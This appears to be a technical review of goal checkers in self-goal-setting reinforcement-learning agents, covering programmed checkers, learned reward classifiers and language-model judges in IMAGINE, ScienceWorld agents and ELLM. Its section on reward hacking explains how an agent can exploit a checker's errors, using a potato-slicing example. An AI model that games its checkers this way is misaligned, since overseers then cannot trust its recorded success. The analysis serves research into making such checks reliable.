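# Programmed goal checkers and language-model judges in agents that set their own goals

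## Why an agent that sets its own goals needs something to check them

An autotelic agent (from the Greek *autos*, self, and *telos*, end or goal) is a learning system that generates its own goals, pursues them and learns to master them. The idea comes largely from developmental robotics, which models how children acquire skills. It is appealing because a machine left in a rich environment might learn many skills without anyone setting each exercise. A child at play invents a problem, tries to solve it and can usually tell whether the attempt worked, but an artificial agent needs a component to check whether it has reached its goal.

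The goal checker is the component that decides, after an attempt, whether the agent achieved its goal. It can be a few lines of code that inspect a simulated world, a program that plays the part of a parent, or a large language model that reads a log of what the agent did. When a user or designer assigns a goal, that person can normally say in advance what counts as success. But an agent may set itself a goal that nobody had thought of before, and then the checker alone has to determine what counts as success.

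### Rewards and goals

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The agent picks its actions using a rule called its policy. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over an attempt, usually with later rewards counting for less. Ordinarily, an engineer writes one reward function for one task, and the agent sees only the rewards it earns, not the function.

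Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning trains a single policy for many goals by giving it the goal along with the state. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020), a survey of the field, defines a goal as a compact description paired with a function that measures progress towards what the description names. In the simplest case, the function is a yes-or-no test, R(s, g), which equals 1 if state s satisfies goal g and 0 otherwise. For a robot arm that has to move a box to a target point, R can equal 1 whenever the box is within a fixed distance of the point.

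A checker that tests single states still needs a rule for scoring a whole attempt. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025), which trains a language-model agent to choose among a large set of goals written in words, counts an attempt as a success if any state along the way passes the test. Under this rule, the chance of a false success grows with the length of the attempt. If a checker wrongly passed one unsuccessful state in a hundred, at random, an attempt of 25 steps that never reached the goal would still have a 22% chance of counting as a success. Some goals can't be checked from single states at all. To tell whether the agent opened the fridge before it cut the potato, a checker has to read the sequence of states, because no single state shows the order.

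In the standard multi-goal setting, the experimenter gives a goal-conditioned agent its goals and their reward functions. Colas and colleagues call such an agent autotelic if it selects its own goals, even from a list that engineers wrote. In more ambitious designs, the environment has no reward function, and the agent must also come up with the goals and a way to score them.

### The autotelic loop

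The goal "slice the yellow potato" is close to one that *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models* (Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues, 2023) lists for an agent in a kitchen simulated in text. An autotelic agent would handle it in five steps.

1. Generate: the agent produces the goal, or draws it from the goals it already knows.
2. Attempt: the policy, with the goal as an input, acts for a fixed number of steps, and the agent stores what happened.
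3. Check: the goal checker decides whether the agent sliced the yellow potato.
4. Relabel: the agent looks for other goals that the same attempt achieved, and stores the attempt as a success at those.
5. Learn: the agent updates its policy from the stored attempts and their rewards, and updates the way it picks goals.

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the fourth step, hindsight relabelling. It gives the example of a hockey player who shoots and misses the net to the right. An ordinary algorithm learns little from the miss, but the shot would have scored had the net been further to the right, so the agent can store it as a good example of reaching that other spot. In a toy problem where the agent flips bits one at a time to match a target string, a standard algorithm solved strings of up to 13 bits, and adding relabelling raised that to 50.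 The experimenters assigned those targets, but the method doesn't depend on who chose the goal. It requires a way to name, for any state, a goal which that state satisfies. For positions on a table this is easy, because the goal is where the object ended up. For goals in words, something has to describe what the agent did, and if the description is wrong, the agent stores a success at something it didn't do.

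The checker's verdict affects three parts of this loop: the training reward, the record of which goals the agent has mastered, and the choice of the next goal. Training rewards make the agent more likely to repeat the actions that led to a "yes" when the same goal comes up again, so a mistaken "yes" teaches it to associate the goal's wording with the wrong behaviour.

The other two are easiest to see in *CURIOUS* (Colas, Fournier and colleagues, 2018), in which a simulated robot arm learns to reach, push, lift and stack. In about one attempt in ten, the agent tests itself without the random variation it uses to explore, and stores a 1 for success or a 0 for failure. Its competence at a type of goal is the average of its most recent results for that type, and its learning progress is that average minus the average for the previous window of tests. The more its competence has changed, in either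 direction, the more likely the agent is to practise that type of goal, though every type keeps a small constant chance of being picked. The agent therefore spends little time on what it has already mastered or cannot do at all, and it returns to skills it is losing. It uses the same probabilities to choose which stored experience to train on.

Other agents use their record of the goals they have reached to create new ones. In the text kitchen, a language model invents new goals from this record, so a goal wrongly recorded as reached can become part of later goals.

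### Who or what gives the verdict

Suppose an agent has set itself the goal of slicing a yellow potato and has just finished its attempt. A programmed checker is human-written code that reads the state of the environment. The simulation stores the attributes of every object, so the code can look up the potato and test whether it is sliced. Researchers call such a checker an oracle when they treat its result as the truth. It is fast and always gives the same answer for the same state, but it works only for goals that somebody has written a test for. Designers extend it to more goals with a goal grammar, a fixed set of words and rules that generates every goal they have provided for. With a handful of verbs, colours and objects, one routine can check hundreds of goals.

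A simulated social partner is a program that stands in for a human caregiver. After the agent's attempt, it describes what the agent has just achieved ("open the drawer", "slice the yellow potato"), and the agent has succeeded if its goal is among the descriptions. The partner still relies on code that people wrote to recognise what happens in the kitchen, so it can describe only what that code covers.

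An agent can also learn a classifier of success from the partner's descriptions, as in *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020). The final state of an attempt is an example of success when paired with a sentence the partner produced about it, and an example of failure when paired with a known sentence the partner did not produce. A classifier trained on sliced apples and fried yellow potatoes may recognise a sliced yellow potato that the partner has never mentioned. Whether it does depends on how well the neural network generalises, which no programmer has guaranteed.

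A language-model judge needs no such training, and nobody has to write a separate check for a goal about potatoes. The judge receives the goal as a sentence, along with a record of the attempt, and returns yes or no. The record can be a text log or, for a vision-language model, images or video.

A generated checker combines the last approach with the first. A language model reads the goal and writes code to check it, such as a function that returns true when an object of type "potato" and colour "yellow" is sliced. From then on, the code alone determines whether the goal has been met. Its results are repeatable, and a person can read it. But if the model mistranslated the goal, the code will repeat the mistake at every attempt.

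### Errors, and what they do to practice

Suppose the goal is to slice the yellow potato. A false positive is a failed attempt that the checker counts as a success, such as when the agent slices the red potato and gets its reward. A false negative is a successful attempt that the checker counts as a failure. This can happen when the agent picks up the yellow potato and slices it, but the log line for the cut mentions only "the potato". A judge that fails to track which potato the agent was holding then marks the attempt as a failure.

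The harm done by a given error rate depends on how often the agent already succeeds. Suppose a checker passes 10% of failures and rejects 10% of successes, and an agent slices the yellow potato in 5% of its attempts. In 1,000 attempts, the agent receives 45 deserved rewards and 95 undeserved ones, so about two-thirds of its rewards are false. If the agent succeeded in 90% of its attempts, almost all of its rewards from the same checker would be deserved. Autotelic agents constantly start on goals they cannot yet reach, and a fallible checker's rewards are least reliable for those goals.

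A checker's errors also affect which goals the agent chooses, though less obviously. If p is the true success rate, α is the share of failures that the checker passes and β is the share of successes that it rejects, the agent records a success rate of α + p(1 − α − β). As long as α and β stay constant, they reduce measured progress but don't create false progress. With both at 10%, a true rise from 20% to 70% is recorded as a rise from 26% to 66%.

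Problems start when α changes. Suppose the agent never slices the yellow potato but gradually finds a behaviour that the checker accepts, so that α rises from 10% to 60%. Recorded success rises by 50 points, more than the honest learner's 40, and an agent that follows learning progress will practise this goal more, even though it is being misled. Once α levels off, measured progress falls to zero, and the agent moves on with the goal recorded as largely mastered. When β is very high, real improvement barely registers, and the agent drops a goal it was learning.

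A checker's errors affect some rules for choosing goals more than others. Some agents prefer goals of intermediate difficulty, which they reach only some of the time. Colas and colleagues' survey points out that a goal can look intermediate because the environment sometimes makes it impossible, and that using learning progress to choose goals helps to avoid this mistake. A checker that passes 40% of attempts at an impossible goal also makes it look intermediate, and learning progress again offers partial protection. Newer methods can spread an error to more goals. Gaven and colleagues train a language model to predict the agent's competence from past outcomes, so that a result on one goal also updates the estimates for similar goals. A false success at slicing the yellow potato would then raise the estimate for slicing the red one too.

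### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means obtaining reward from the goal checker without achieving the intended goal. It is called judge exploitation when it works through the errors of a language-model judge. A single false positive may be bad luck, so reward hacking refers to a policy that obtains them repeatedly.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a true reward and a proxy, the imperfect reward that the agent receives, hackable if the two rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Suppose the goal is to slice the yellow potato, but the programmer forgot to check the colour, so the checker passes any sliced potato. The red potato lies on the counter and the yellow one is in a closed cupboard. One policy slices the red potato every time, for a proxy score of 1 and a true score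 of 0. Another searches for the yellow potato, slices it in six attempts out of ten and otherwise slices nothing, for a score of 0.6 on both. Training on the proxy favours the first policy, even though it never reaches the goal.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if the agent may adopt any policy, including random mixtures of behaviour, a pair of rewards avoids this problem only if the two rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. Almost any imperfect checker is therefore hackable in principle. The theorem shows that some change of policy would raise the checker's reward while lowering the true reward, but it does not show that training will find that change. Skalse and colleagues call their definitions conservative. Experiments are needed to measure how often agents find such changes.

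Later papers define reward hacking differently. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) counts a policy as reward hacking only if it earns less true reward than a baseline policy. An agent that used to slice nothing and now slices the red potato is not hacking under this definition, since its true score was zero before and is still zero. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) requires only that the proxy greatly exceed the true reward for some action in some state, so slicing the red potato counts. This looser test seems more useful for self-set goals, because a new goal often has no competent baseline to compare against, and a false entry in the record of mastered goals does damage whether or not the true reward fell.

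### Reach against reliability

A checker can be wrong about a goal the agent invented if the goal is a sentence, because the words already have a meaning among people. For example, a checker that accepts red potatoes is wrong about the goal "yellow potato". If the goal is only a point in some internal space, the checker cannot be wrong in this way, because the goal-achievement function defines what achieving the goal means. Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues (2021) argue in *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* that an agent which decided everything on its own, with no regard for anyone's needs, would be useless and perhaps dangerous, and that people should be able to influence an autotelic agent's goals by teaching it. That requires the agent and the people around it to mean roughly the same thing by "yellow potato".

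The designer must therefore choose between a programmed checker and a language-model judge. A programmed checker can be close to perfect on the goals its programmer foresaw, but it cannot check any others. This is true even when it covers a very large set of goals. The survey describes a system by Stooke and colleagues (2021) in which goals are logical combinations of relations such as being near, seeing or holding an object. There are enormously many combinations, but none includes slicing. A language-model judge accepts any goal written as a sentence, but it can be wrong about any of them. Suppose the agent sets itself the goal "slice the yellow potato thinly enough to fry", and the simulation doesn't store thickness. A programmer would notice that there is nothing to test, but a language-model judge may well answer that the goal has been met.

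## IMAGINE: a small grammar and a simulated social partner

IMAGINE (Intrinsic Motivations And Goal INvention for Exploration) is an agent that Colas and colleagues built in 2020. It learns to classify success from a partner's descriptions, and it invents goals by recombining words it has heard. Its goals, including the invented ones, are few enough to list, so we can tell for each one whether the verdict is based on code that people wrote or on a neural network's extrapolation from other goals.

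### Playground and its 256 goals

The agent moves around Playground, a simulated flat square, and has a gripper that can hold one object at a time. Each episode (one attempt in a fresh scene) has three objects, drawn from 32 types: ten animals, ten plants, ten pieces of furniture and two supplies, water and food. Every object is red, green or blue, and its size, shade and starting position vary. Animals grow when the agent brings them food or water, plants grow only when it brings them water, and furniture never grows.

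The agent receives a list of numbers rather than an image. The list contains the position of the agent's body, the state of its gripper, and, for each object, its type, position, colour and size and whether the gripper is holding it. It also contains the change in each of these numbers since the episode began. It does not include categories such as "animal" and "plant", so the agent can learn only through language that a dog and a parrot have something in common.

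A goal grammar with three predicates generates everything the agent can achieve:

- *Go* takes one of nine zones, as in "go bottom left".
- *Grasp* takes a colour (or "any") and an object or category, as in "grasp red cat" or "grasp any furniture". It also allows "grasp any blue thing".
- *Grow* follows the same pattern but covers only living things, as in "grow green animal".

Colas and colleagues report 256 goals, although their printed word lists give 255 (9 for *go*, 151 for *grasp* and 95 for *grow*). They kept 64 as a test set that the partner never mentions. For example, the agent hears about growing animals and grasping plants, but never about growing plants.

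### What the partner tells the agent

The simulated social partner is a hard-coded function that takes the final state of an episode and returns descriptions such as "you grasp red door". The agent drops the "you" and adds "grasp red door" to its list of known goals. This list is empty at the start, so the agent's first goals come from the partner's descriptions.

Colas and colleagues assume that the partner is precise (its descriptions are always true), exhaustive (it gives every true description of the final state that the training goals allow) and fully present (it does this after every episode).

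Suppose the agent ends an episode holding a red cat. The partner returns "grasp red cat", "grasp any cat", "grasp any red thing" and several more, which the agent uses as examples of success. The agent uses "grasp blue dog", a known goal that the partner did not mention, as an example of failure. The examples of success are trustworthy because the partner is precise. An omitted goal is evidence of failure only because the partner is also exhaustive, meaning that it leaves nothing out.

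"Grasp red animal" is also true of this scene, but the partner does not mention it because it is a test goal. The agent draws its examples of failure only from goals it has already heard, so it has no data on "grasp red animal" rather than a false example of failure.

The partner also arranges the scene to suit the goal. When the agent picks a goal that names a red cat, the partner puts a red cat in the square, and when the goal begins with "grow", it adds a supply. This way, the agent doesn't waste attempts looking for a cat that isn't there.

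### The learned reward function

The partner's descriptions never reward the agent directly. They train a reward function, and this function issues the rewards, for goals the partner describes as well as for goals it doesn't. For a scene with three objects, it has the form

R(s, g) = OR[ f(s₁ ⊙ w), f(s₂ ⊙ w), f(s₃ ⊙ w) ].

A small network first processes the goal g word by word and turns it into 100 numbers. Another layer uses these to compute w, a list of weights between 0 and 1. The vector sᵢ holds the numbers that describe the agent's body and object i, and ⊙ multiplies each of them by its weight, which emphasizes the features relevant to the goal. The same network f then scores each object, and the OR returns 1 if at least one score is above 0.5. For "grasp red cat", the function checks whether any object is a red cat in the gripper.

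This design builds in the assumption that what holds for one object holds for another. When Colas and colleagues instead tried a flat network, which lacks this assumption and takes in the whole scene at once, it performed too badly even on the training goals to support learning.

However, the OR makes false successes more likely as the number of objects grows, because each extra object is another chance for f to wrongly accept one. *Deep Sets for Generalization in RL* (Karch, Colas and colleagues, 2020), a companion paper, points out that a perfect OR is unaffected by the number of objects, but this holds only if the scores it receives are correct. If f wrongly accepted 2% of objects, independently of one another, the false success rate would be about 6% in a scene with three objects and 18% in a scene with ten.

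The accuracy of the reward function also depends on the agent's skill. Karch and colleagues first trained it on 50,000 episodes in which the agent acted at random, and it performed poorly because random behaviour produces few examples of success for some goals. They got good results only with episodes from an agent that had learned alongside its reward function. Unlike a programmed checker, which works equally well at any skill level, a learned reward function is least accurate when the agent is least skilled, which is also when false rewards make up the largest share of the total.

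Hindsight relabelling makes the agent depend even more on the reward function. The function checks each stored step against 40 candidate goals, and about half the time the agent replaces the original goal with one that the step appears to satisfy. With this many checks, even a function that wrongly accepted only 1% of unmet goals would find at least one false match in about a third of scans.

### Inventing goals by swapping words

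IMAGINE invents goals without a language model. If two known goals differ by a single word, the agent treats those two words as interchangeable. For example, if it knows "grasp red lion" and "grow red lion", it turns "grasp green tree" into "grow green tree". Because the rule ignores meaning, the agent also treats "any" and "red" as interchangeable, and turns "grasp any blue thing" into "grasp red blue thing".

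Once the agent knows all the training goals, the rule produces 136 new sentences. Of these, 56 are test goals (87.5% of the test set). Another 56 are instructions to grow furniture or supplies, such as "grow red lamp" or "grow any water". Twelve are odd directions, such as "go center top". Colas and colleagues classify the last twelve, such as "go left right", as syntactically incorrect.

They define this method's precision (a different use of the word from the partner's precision) as the share of invented goals that are achievable, and report it as 45%. But 56 out of 136 is 41%. They do not explain the difference. The most likely reason is that they left out the twelve syntactically incorrect sentences, since 56 out of 124 is 45%.

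When the agent is allowed to invent goals, it draws half its targets from the invented set. If it draws evenly within that set, about 29% of all its attempts are at goals it cannot achieve.

The partner never describes any of these 136 goals, because its code covers only the training goals. When the agent attempts "grow green tree", a classifier determines whether it succeeded. That classifier was trained on examples of animals growing and plants in the gripper, and must generalize from them to a plant growing. The agent therefore practises goals outside the training set using its own classifier, without a programmed check.

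### How well the classifier extrapolates

Colas and colleagues designed the test goals to require different kinds of extrapolation. They evaluated the reward function with the F1 score, which combines the share of its "yes" outputs that are correct with the share of real successes it detects. An F1 of 1 means both shares are 100%. They plotted the scores for each kind of goal as curves and summarised them in words.

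| What the test goal requires | Example | Number of goals | Reward function | Policy, before practising the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A known colour and a known object, never heard together | grasp red tree | 4 | Good | Excellent |
| A known verb and a known category, never heard together | grasp any animal | 4 | Good | Excellent |
| A known verb and a known object, never heard together | grasp any fly | 4 | Good | Excellent |
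| A known verb that works differently for the new objects | grow any plant | 44 | Good | Right about half the time |
| A word the agent has never heard | grasp red flower | 8 | Poor | Fails |

Karch and colleagues are less positive about similar curves, and write that the reward function seems to extrapolate less well than the policy, especially for goals like "grasp red tree" and "grasp any fly". Both papers warn that these scores may not reflect the reward function's outputs during learning, because the test episodes came from a different agent.

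In a separate test on recorded episodes, the reward function averaged an F1 of 0.98 on the training goals and 0.64 on the test goals. An F1 of 0.64 means about nine errors, counting both false positives and false negatives, for every eight successes correctly recognised. The "flower" goals account for only part of the drop. Even if all eight scored zero, the other 56 would average 0.73. Using the same recordings and a slightly different network, Karch and colleagues obtained 0.94 on 11 test goals that recombine known words, such as "grasp any animal". If the original network did equally well on its 12 goals of this sort, the 44 goals about growing plants cannot have averaged more than about 0.67. This estimate combines results from two networks, but it suggests that "good" overstates the reward function's performance on the plant goals.

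#### "Grow plant"

Before the agent has practised growing plants, it treats them like animals and brings food or water equally often. According to Colas and colleagues, the reward function correctly rewards the agent only for bringing water. The policy gradually adapts, and the agent brings water more often, although the partner has never said that plants can grow.

The classifier's weights help explain how it can be right about something nobody taught the agent. For *grow* goals, they emphasise the change in an object's size since the start of the episode. Plants get bigger when they receive water but not when they receive food, so a classifier that has learned to recognise growth in animals can recognise it in plants without any information about water. The policy's task is harder because it has to learn what causes the growth. One reviewer of the paper by Colas and colleagues said that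 inventing goals helps because it is easier to learn a reward function that generalises than a policy that does.

The success also depends heavily on the design of Playground, which represents growth by the same numerical change for a dog and a cactus. If plants had shown growth by changing colour, a classifier trained on animals would probably have rejected every plant that grew.

#### "Flower"

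The agent encounters flowers in Playground, but the partner never uses the word "flower". A person who heard "grasp red flower" could guess that the unfamiliar word refers to the one object that has no name yet. The classifier fails on this sentence, even though "grasp" and "red" are familiar, because the unknown word disturbs the encoding of the whole sentence. This does limited damage because the agent can only recombine words it has heard, so it never sets itself a goal about flowers. An agent that took its goals from a richer source of language could set itself goals containing unfamiliar words, which the classifier might misjudge.

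#### "Grow lamp"

No attempt at "grow red lamp" can succeed, so every "yes" would be a false positive. A classifier that relies on the change in size should output "no", because lamps never grow. However, Colas and colleagues do not report an error rate for impossible goals, and one of their reviewers asked what happens when the agent imagines such a goal.

"Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration" reports that agents that invent goals bring food and water to furniture more often than agents that don't. It counts this as useful exploration and compares it to a child trying to feed a doll. The comparison is fair if the agent is applying what it learned about animals. But an agent that received false rewards for watering lamps would behave the same way, and we can't distinguish the two by counting visits to lamps.

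Colas and colleagues suggest, but did not build, a filter for invented goals. Several separately trained reward functions would evaluate the same episodes, and the agent would drop the goals on which they disagree. This might remove nonsense such as "go left right". It would not help with "grow lamp" if all the reward functions had learned the same wrong rule, since they would then agree.

### Does practising on these verdicts help?

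Averaged over ten training runs, agents that invented goals succeeded at 76% of attempts at the test goals, compared with 51% for agents that did not. The difference is far too large to be due to chance. The learned verdicts were therefore good enough, on balance, to improve the agent at goals on which it never received outside feedback. On the training goals, the success rate was 95%.

The improvement requires a policy that also treats objects separately. With a flat policy and the same reward function, the success rate was 15% with invented goals and 17% without. The improvement also depends on the mix of goals. An agent given only the achievable test goals did no better than one using the substitution rule, so the impossible goals the rule produced did little harm. When Colas and colleagues added random strings of words, which lowered the achievable share to 30%, the benefit was no longer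 statistically significant.

In another variant, the agent was allowed to invent only about half as many goals. It got better at growing the plants it had practised on, and improved about as much on plants it had never set as a goal. Skills spread between similar goals, as the designers intended. A mistake in judging whether one goal had been met would presumably spread to similar goals too.

### When the partner is mostly absent

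Real caregivers don't describe everything after every attempt, so Colas and colleagues relaxed two of their three assumptions, with five training runs for each condition. When the partner was present in only 10% of episodes, spread at random over training, agents that invented goals did about as well on the test goals as agents that invented none but always had a partner. When the partner was present only in the first 10% of episodes, the agents that invented goals did significantly better than that baseline. Early descriptions help more, presumably because the agent then has a usable classifier for the rest of its training.

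In another test, the partner named just one goal that the agent had achieved and one that it had not, either after every episode or after half of them. These agents again performed as well as agents that received full descriptions but did not invent goals. The negative example matters because the partner now leaves out some true descriptions, so the agent can't treat a missing description as a sign of failure.

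The social partner's descriptions are true in every experiment. A reviewer asked why, and the paper leaves unreliable feedback to future work. The experiments therefore show that a learned checker can work with few descriptions, but they don't test whether it can work with false ones, which a human caregiver or a language model in the same role will sometimes give.

### What an overseer can do with a finite list

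The overseer of an agent like IMAGINE can read every goal before training starts and remove any that seem pointless or unwanted. The substitution rule is fixed, so the 136 invented goals are as predictable as the original ones. The overseer can also write a test for each goal that makes sense and compare the classifier's outputs with the test results. Colas and colleagues could measure an F1 of 0.64 only because they had the right answers for goals they withheld from the agent.

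Choosing which goals to describe gives an overseer only limited control over which goals the agent pursues. The partner withheld 64 goals, and the agent reinvented 56 of them from other sentences. It could not invent the other eight, which contain the word "flower". To keep the agent from pursuing a goal, an overseer would have to withhold one of its words altogether or delete the goal from the invented list.

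The partner also cannot ask the agent for anything, since it speaks only after the agent has acted. In their checklist of what makes an agent teachable, Sigaud and colleagues, two of whom worked on IMAGINE, credit IMAGINE with sensitivity to social signals and transparency about its tasks, but find that a tutor cannot regulate its motivation, for example by drawing it towards a goal the tutor has chosen.

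The list is readable because it leaves out many kinds of goal. Two of the reviewers thought 256 goals were very few. The list has no goals about order ("grasp the cat, then go left"), number ("grow two dogs") or manner ("grow the dog without touching the food"). The partner describes only the final state, so an agent that knocked every other object about on its way to the red cat would get the same description as one that went straight there. Changing the word order can also exclude a goal. A person would take "go right bottom" to mean the bottom right corner, but Colas and colleagues class it as unachievable.

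Extending the list takes human work in several places. Karch and colleagues added goals about the position of one object relative to another, such as grasping something that was to the right of a dog when the episode began. Before the agent could have any goals of this kind, they had to define "right of", relabel the recorded episodes with the new descriptions, and redesign the function to score pairs of objects instead of single objects. The new function reached an F1 of 0.92 on the two-object training goals and 0.97 on the test goals, although there were only two test goals.

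## Text goals matched against programmed descriptions: ScienceWorld agents and ELLM

Every new kind of goal in IMAGINE needed new code. If an environment already provides text descriptions, a designer can avoid much of that work by comparing two texts to check a goal. Two early systems, both from 2023, do this. In one, agents exploring a simulated kitchen take their goals from the kitchen's text descriptions, and the check requires an exact match. In the other, called ELLM, a language model proposes goals in its own words, and the check accepts an approximate match.

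### Exact matching in ScienceWorld

In *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents*, Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues (2022) argued that text-only worlds are a good place to study agents that set their own goals in language. Goals and observations are both sentences, so checking a goal doesn't require connecting words to pixels. In *A Song of Ice and Fire*, Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues (2023) tested such agents in ScienceWorld, a simulated household built around elementary-school science. They kept the agents in the kitchen, where the hardest goals involve freezing and boiling water. At each step the agent reads the result of its last action, a description of the room and a list of what it is carrying, then picks one of about 800 valid actions.

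A goal is a piece of the room description, such as "a sink, which is turned on. In the sink is: a substance called water." The agent achieves the goal if that exact string appears in the current description, and the reward function then returns 1. This rule covers several kinds of task. If the string names something inside a closed fridge, the agent has to open the fridge, and if it names something that doesn't exist yet, such as steam, the agent has to make it.

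ScienceWorld prints the description from its own record of the objects, so a match is reliable evidence about the kitchen. But the wording can be a poor guide to what a person would want. "A substance called sodium chloride" is true from the start because the kitchen has a jar of salt, so the agent can achieve this goal by doing nothing. If the agent leaves a full cup in the running sink, the description should mention a glass cup containing water, and the sink goal above would fail, even though a person who had asked for water in the sink might well be satisfied.

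#### Selective and exhaustive feedback

After each attempt, a social peer (a program much like IMAGINE's simulated partner) names goals that the agent achieved at any point during the attempt. It names only goals from a list of 14 that the experimenters care about. The agent adds the named goals to the list it draws future goals from, and stores the attempt as a success at each of them.

Teodorescu and colleagues compared this selective peer with an exhaustive one that named everything the agent had achieved. They scored the agents on the 14 goals and averaged ten runs for each condition. Agents with the selective peer scored 72 overall and 51 on the hard goals, which require getting some water first. Agents with the exhaustive peer scored 0 on both. Agents without a peer, which learned only when they happened to reach the goal they were aiming for, scored 4. The comparison is a little uneven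 because the exhaustive runs stopped after 400,000 steps and the others continued to 800,000.

The exhaustive peer's descriptions were all true, but there were too many of them. Most actions change some description, and containers can be nested several levels deep, so the agent collected about 50,000 goals. It drew goals evenly from this list, both for new attempts and for replay. One of the 14 goals therefore came up only about once in 3,600 draws, and the agent almost never trained on a reward for it. Another result supports this explanation. When agents with the selective peer replayed goals in proportion to how much experience they had stored for each, which favours easy goals, their score fell from 72 to 50.

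The agent that scored 0 may still have learned something, since the evaluation covered only the 14 goals. Mastering hundreds of arrangements of crockery, for example, would not have raised its score. The experiment mainly measures whether feedback steers the agent towards what the experimenters wanted.

IMAGINE's agent treated any goal its partner didn't mention as a failure, so the partner had to name every goal the agent achieved, but there were fewer than 200 possible goals. In ScienceWorld, a string search already checks whether each listed goal was achieved, so the peer can leave out achieved goals without their being counted as failures.

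Exact matching also makes impossible goals fairly harmless. In another condition, agents had the 14 goals plus 100 impossible ones, each consisting of "a substance called" and a made-up word. They scored 68, not significantly below 72. Chasing a nonexistent substance still led them to interesting parts of the kitchen, and the string search never rewarded them for finding it.

The drawback is that these agents can only set themselves goals that are phrases the environment has already printed and the peer has already named. Teodorescu and colleagues suggest using a language model to imagine new goals and to relax the string matching, but they did not build this.

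### ELLM: rewarding similar wording

*Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (Du, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) presents ELLM (Exploring with LLMs), a method in which a language model suggests goals at every step. No person assigns these goals, but the agent doesn't derive them from its own experience.

The main experiments use Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. The language model, Codex, receives the available verbs, a description of what is in view and the question "What do you do?" It replies with goals such as "chop tree". After the agent acts, a captioner describes the action in words. An encoder called SentenceBERT then turns the caption c and each suggested goal gᵢ into vectors E(c) and E(gᵢ), and the reward depends on the cosine of the angle between them:

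Δ(c, gᵢ) = E(c) · E(gᵢ) / (‖E(c)‖ ‖E(gᵢ)‖)

r = maxᵢ Δ(c, gᵢ) if this exceeds a threshold T, and 0 otherwise.

Identical sentences have a similarity of 1. The agent needs to match only one of the suggestions, and a closer match earns a slightly larger reward. It can earn the reward for each goal only once per episode. Without that restriction, agents repeated a few easy goals.

#### A captioner that describes the attempt

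The programmed captioner is a lookup table that gives each action a fixed phrase, such as "eat cow". Du and colleagues do not give the value of T they used with it. The value probably mattered little, because the prompt contained seven example goals in the same short format as the captions, and the model's suggestions often matched a caption word for word. The model suggested 51 different goals, and the agent earned rewards for 21 of them. Ten of those 21 were sensible, and six of the ten were among the examples in the prompt. The free-text goals were much less varied here than one might expect.

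This captioner describes what the agent tried to do. It credits an action if the agent performs it in front of the right object, so an agent that tries to mine stone without a pickaxe can receive the reward for mining stone. That reward is a false positive, even though the checker works exactly as programmed. About a third of all rewards were for goals the paper classes as lacking common sense, a class that includes "mine grass" and "make diamond".

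The agents nevertheless explored well. Crafter has 22 achievements, which *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes as a hierarchy up to eight levels deep, ending with collecting a diamond. ELLM agents unlocked about six per episode, compared with nine for agents whose goals and rewards came from hand-written code and fewer than three for agents that only sought novelty. In a further test, ELLM was the only method with some success on all seven tasks that people had assigned, such as attacking a cow or making a wooden sword. These results show that the suggested goals were useful practice, but they give little evidence about whether each reward was deserved, because the scores count what the agent achieved regardless of which goal earned the reward.

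#### One missed paraphrase and one false match

A programmed captioner needs access to the game's internal state or to labelled actions. To test what happens without that access, Du and colleagues trained a captioner on 847 human-written descriptions and 900 synthetic ones. It compares the scene before and after an action and describes the change in full sentences, such as "You built a sword out of wood." Because these sentences vary more than the programmed phrases, the researchers lowered T to 0.5.

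Suppose the language model suggests "chop grass". In Crafter, chopping grass can yield a sapling, and the programmed description mentions the sapling but not the chopping. When the agent chops the grass, the captioner produces something like "You collected a sapling from the ground." The agent has achieved the goal, but the caption and the goal share no important words. Their similarity falls below 0.5, so the agent gets no reward. This happened every time in the paper's test.

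"Chop tree" and "chop grass" differ by one word, and the encoder places them close together. The paper reports that an agent that chops a tree is also highly likely to satisfy the check for "chop grass".

Adjusting the threshold T can't fix both errors. T would have to drop below 0.5 to accept the sapling sentence, and the check would then accept even more captions about trees. Raising T to reject those captions would put the sapling sentence further from passing. Similarity measures how related two sentences are, so a sentence about the wrong object can score higher than a correct description that uses different words from the goal.

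On average, this check missed 11% of real achievements. False positives were also common, especially between achievements that share a word such as "wood", "stone" or "collect". ELLM with the learned captioner still explored fairly well over three runs, though worse than with the programmed one, and Du and colleagues call the method robust to imperfect captions. That conclusion is reasonable for exploration, because an agent that chops a tree and receives the reward for chopping grass has still done something useful, and some versions of ELLM never show the agent its goals at all. These errors would do more harm to an autotelic agent that records which goals it has mastered, because it would list "chop grass" as a skill after practising on trees.

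### What the captioner has no words for

A better encoder might tell trees from grass, and encoders have improved since 2023, but it would not help with goals that the captioner cannot describe. The programmed captioner's word lists contain 19 nouns and seven verbs that take an object, which combine into 133 phrases. Codex could suggest "place lava" or "make path", but neither "lava" nor "path" is among the nouns, so such goals never earned a reward. This did no harm in this case, because the game doesn't allow those actions.

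One of the seven assigned tasks, placing two plants in a row, is more instructive because the agent can do it. Du and colleagues note that no agent could have learned this from ELLM's rewards alone, since the captioner that describes the scene to the language model has no term for a row. It lists the kinds of object in view but not their number or arrangement, so the model is unlikely to suggest planting a row.

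Suppose it suggests "plant two saplings in a row" anyway. Each time the agent plants something, the caption is "place plant". If the similarity between the two phrases is below T, the agent never gets a reward, even if it plants a row. If the similarity is above T, the agent gets the reward as soon as it places the first plant. In both cases the reward is the same for a row as for two plants at opposite ends of the map, so the agent cannot learn the difference through practice. An exact match would never reward a goal outside the captioner's vocabulary, but matching by similarity adds a second way to fail, because it can reward the agent for doing something similar instead.

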